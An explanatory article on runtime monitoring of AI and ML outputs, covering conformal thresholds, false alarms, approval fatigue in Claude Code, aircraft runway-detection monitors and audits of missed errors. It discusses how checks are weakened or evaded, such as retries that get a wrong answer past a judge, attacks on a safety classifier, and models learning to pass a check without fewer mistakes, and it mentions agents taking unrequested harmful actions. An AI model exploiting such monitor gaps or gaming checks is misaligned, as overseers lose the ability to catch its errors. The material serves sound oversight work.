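To set a threshold, an operator needs a sample of outputs that someone has labeled. She could pick the threshold that gives the desired false-alarm rate on the sample, but the rate on new outputs may be higher. A conformal threshold allows for this. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, she sorts the scores of n correct outputs from lowest to highest and uses the k-th as the threshold, where

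k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The check flags any output with a higher score.

With 99 correct outputs and an α of 5%, k is 95. A new correct output from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, a 5% chance. This argument works for any score, however bad, as long as the old and new outputs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

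Ordinary methods of setting a threshold can miss a low false-alarm target by a lot. *ConformalGuard* (2026) tested language models that screen emails for phishing. Ordinary methods missed a 1% target by about 1.2 percentage points on average, and with Claude the rate was 3 points too high. In the paper's example, that 3-point error would raise the number of legitimate emails sent to analysts from 500 to 2,000 a day. The conformal threshold stayed within the target on data like the calibration sample.

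In a process with many steps, the operator should apply the method to the highest score in each run, as *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does for robots. Otherwise, a 1% false-alarm rate at each of 100 steps could cause a false alarm in up to 63% of runs if the steps were independent, and in even more if false alarms rarely occurred in the same run. Combining checks causes a similar problem. Liu and colleagues set each of their alarms to a nominal rate of 15%, but the "any" rule raised false alarms in 28% of successful runs.

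*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that the guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples. With a calibration sample of 99 correct outputs and an α of 5%, the actual false-alarm rate will be between about 2% and 9% nine times out of ten. A larger sample narrows this range.

A cap on false alarms does not ensure that a check catches anything. *PrefixGuard* (2026) capped false alarms at 10% when monitoring language-model agents, and the alarm never went off in 25 of 48 tests, counting repeats of the same configuration. In those tests, so many successful runs had the highest possible risk score that the threshold had to be above it.

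An operator can instead cap the miss rate by calibrating on wrong outputs, as *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, 2021) did for warning systems in robotics. To keep misses below 5%, she needs at least 19 wrong outputs and flags everything that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring one. If 1% of outputs are wrong, finding 19 takes about 1,900 labels. A low miss rate may also bring many false alarms, as *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) found for factual errors.

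Both guarantees fail if the data change after calibration. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) studied a filter that removes doubtful claims from a model's answers. When the filter's threshold was calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 but applied to claims written by Qwen3-4B, the share of correct answers could fall below the target. An operator who upgrades her model should therefore recalibrate the filter.

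Calibration can fail even when the model and questions stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) used conformal sets, which are lists of candidate answers meant to include the right one with a chosen probability, in this case 90%. The lists included it only 74% of the time when the model saw other models unanimously give a wrong answer. Models that check each other's work should therefore answer separately, or the operator should calibrate them under the conditions in which they will work.

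### What happens to a flagged output

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes planning the response to an alert as part of deploying a system. The right threshold depends on that response. An operator can tolerate many false alarms if each requires one extra model call, but not if each takes ten minutes of an expert's time. The operator can therefore set a low threshold for a second check by a model and a high one for human review.

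Withholding the answer is the simplest response to a flag. It suits questions that users can get answered another way, but every false alarm withholds a correct answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) sets the threshold for withholding to limit the share of wrong answers among those released. That share is closer to what users care about than the false-alarm rate is.

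Retrying works if the error was a chance slip, but a model may repeat a stable mistake. Retrying until an answer passes can also weaken the check. Suppose a judge model flags a certain wrong answer 70% of the time. If the model being checked is allowed three attempts and gives that answer each time, the answer gets through with probability 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%, compared with 30% if the operator withholds it after the first flag. Limiting retries reduces this problem, as does changing the prompt or model between attempts.

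Sending only flagged outputs to a stronger model costs much less than using that model for everything. The stronger model may still make the same mistake, and it will sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one. For code or a database query, an executable test provides evidence that does not depend on another model's output. When two programs give different results for the same input, that input is a good test case, provided that someone can establish the right result.

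If the output is an action, the system may have to block it before it takes effect. When the classifier in Claude Code blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually causes only one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system prompts a person, or stops if nobody is there.

An alarm that comes too late is of little use, but recall does not measure timing. In *ReAP*, Liu and colleagues compared their robot alarms with an earlier method, FIPER, which had a better balance of recall and false alarms on one control model. On average, FIPER's alarms came almost half a run after the failure began, while *ReAP*'s combined alarms came slightly before it, according to a language model's approximate timings.

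### Too many requests for attention

Asking a person is often the last resort, and it works only if that person examines each request. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each risky action, and they approved 97% of the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on such approvals. During a coding task, 1,053 paid testers each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command among their routine requests. They did not know that their approvals were being studied.

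Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. The testers caught six commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised recall only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, and the testers were not protecting their own files. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been those who clicked through fastest, which would exaggerate the decline. But Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval, compared with 3% of the requests to approve single actions. This suggests that people look carefully at some decisions and that the number of routine requests is part of the problem.

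Hospital alarms provide weaker evidence that false alarms themselves slow people down. Researchers filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children, and only 50 of 11,745 alarms required action, according to *Study* (Becker's Hospital Review). The median response time was 10.4 minutes. Nurses responded more slowly later in their shifts, but the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours made no measurable difference. Nurses may have learned over months or years which alarms to ignore, and a two-hour count would not capture that.

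### Three monitors for landing an aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built and tested a complete set of checks for a safety-critical task. A neural network finds the runway in a camera image so that a landing system can work out the aircraft's position. Three monitors run in order, and the system rejects the image if any of them flags it:

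1. The first checks the operating conditions. It uses the aircraft's position and orientation to confirm that it is on a normal approach, for example between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and rolled by no more than 10 degrees.
2. The second looks for unusual images. It measures brightness, saturation, the amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are), and flags values that were extreme in the training data.
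3. The third runs after the network has produced an output. It groups the internal features of correct detections from training, draws a box around each group and flags a detection whose features fall outside every box.

The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or located it too imprecisely. The rates below are calculated from the published results.

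| Monitor | Recall | False-alarm rate | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Unusual images | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together rejected 41% of all images, yet the error rate among the rest was barely lower than with the third monitor alone. The first two monitors flagged correct outputs almost as often as wrong ones. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined recall is nearly the sum of their separate recalls. The monitors' misses are close to independent, which would give a combined recall of 51%, but the misses of random flags would also be independent, so this does not show that the monitors complement each other.

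The first monitor may still be worth using, because nobody has shown that the network is safe outside its intended conditions, even if it happens to work there. The second monitor is meant for faults that were rare in this test. When Dario and colleagues added medium defocus blur, the network failed on 42% of images, and the second monitor caught every failure only because it rejected every image. With medium frosted blur, the second monitor caught 16% of failures. The researchers conclude that the monitors still reject too many usable images to be deployed in safety-critical systems.

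### Finding out what the checks miss

Dario and colleagues could calculate recall because they had the right answer for every image. In use, an operator has to estimate it by labeling a random sample of unflagged outputs. Suppose the checks flag 1,000 of 10,000 outputs, and reviewers find that 400 of these are wrong. She labels 300 of the other 9,000 and finds six errors, or 2%, which suggests about 180 missed errors in total. Estimated recall is then

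400 / (400 + 180) = 69%.

With only six errors, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 86%. She can make the audit more efficient by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, as long as she gives those outputs less weight in the estimate.

Errors that someone happened to notice cannot replace a random sample. Anthropic collected its set of 52 real dangerous actions from cases where an employee had refused permission or someone had flagged the action later, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic checks. These figures do not measure harm in unflagged sessions.

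Measuring recall with planted errors takes less work, and planted errors can also test the reviewers, as in Anthropic's experiment. But they may be easier to catch than natural errors, as with the flaws that testers plant in models. Claude Code's classifier missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to leak data but 17% of the real dangerous actions, although the two sets also contained different kinds of action. In the landing experiment, the second monitor's recall ranged from 16% to 100% depending on the type and severity of the planted fault, and was 20% on the original images. Planted errors are therefore best for finding out quickly that a check has stopped working, while random audits are best for estimating how many real errors it misses.

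The operator should also withhold some planted errors from the people who improve the check. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks on the classifier, then tested the revised version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The revised classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had worked on. The same caution applies to training the model to pass a check, because the check can lose its value if the model learns to pass it without making fewer mistakes.
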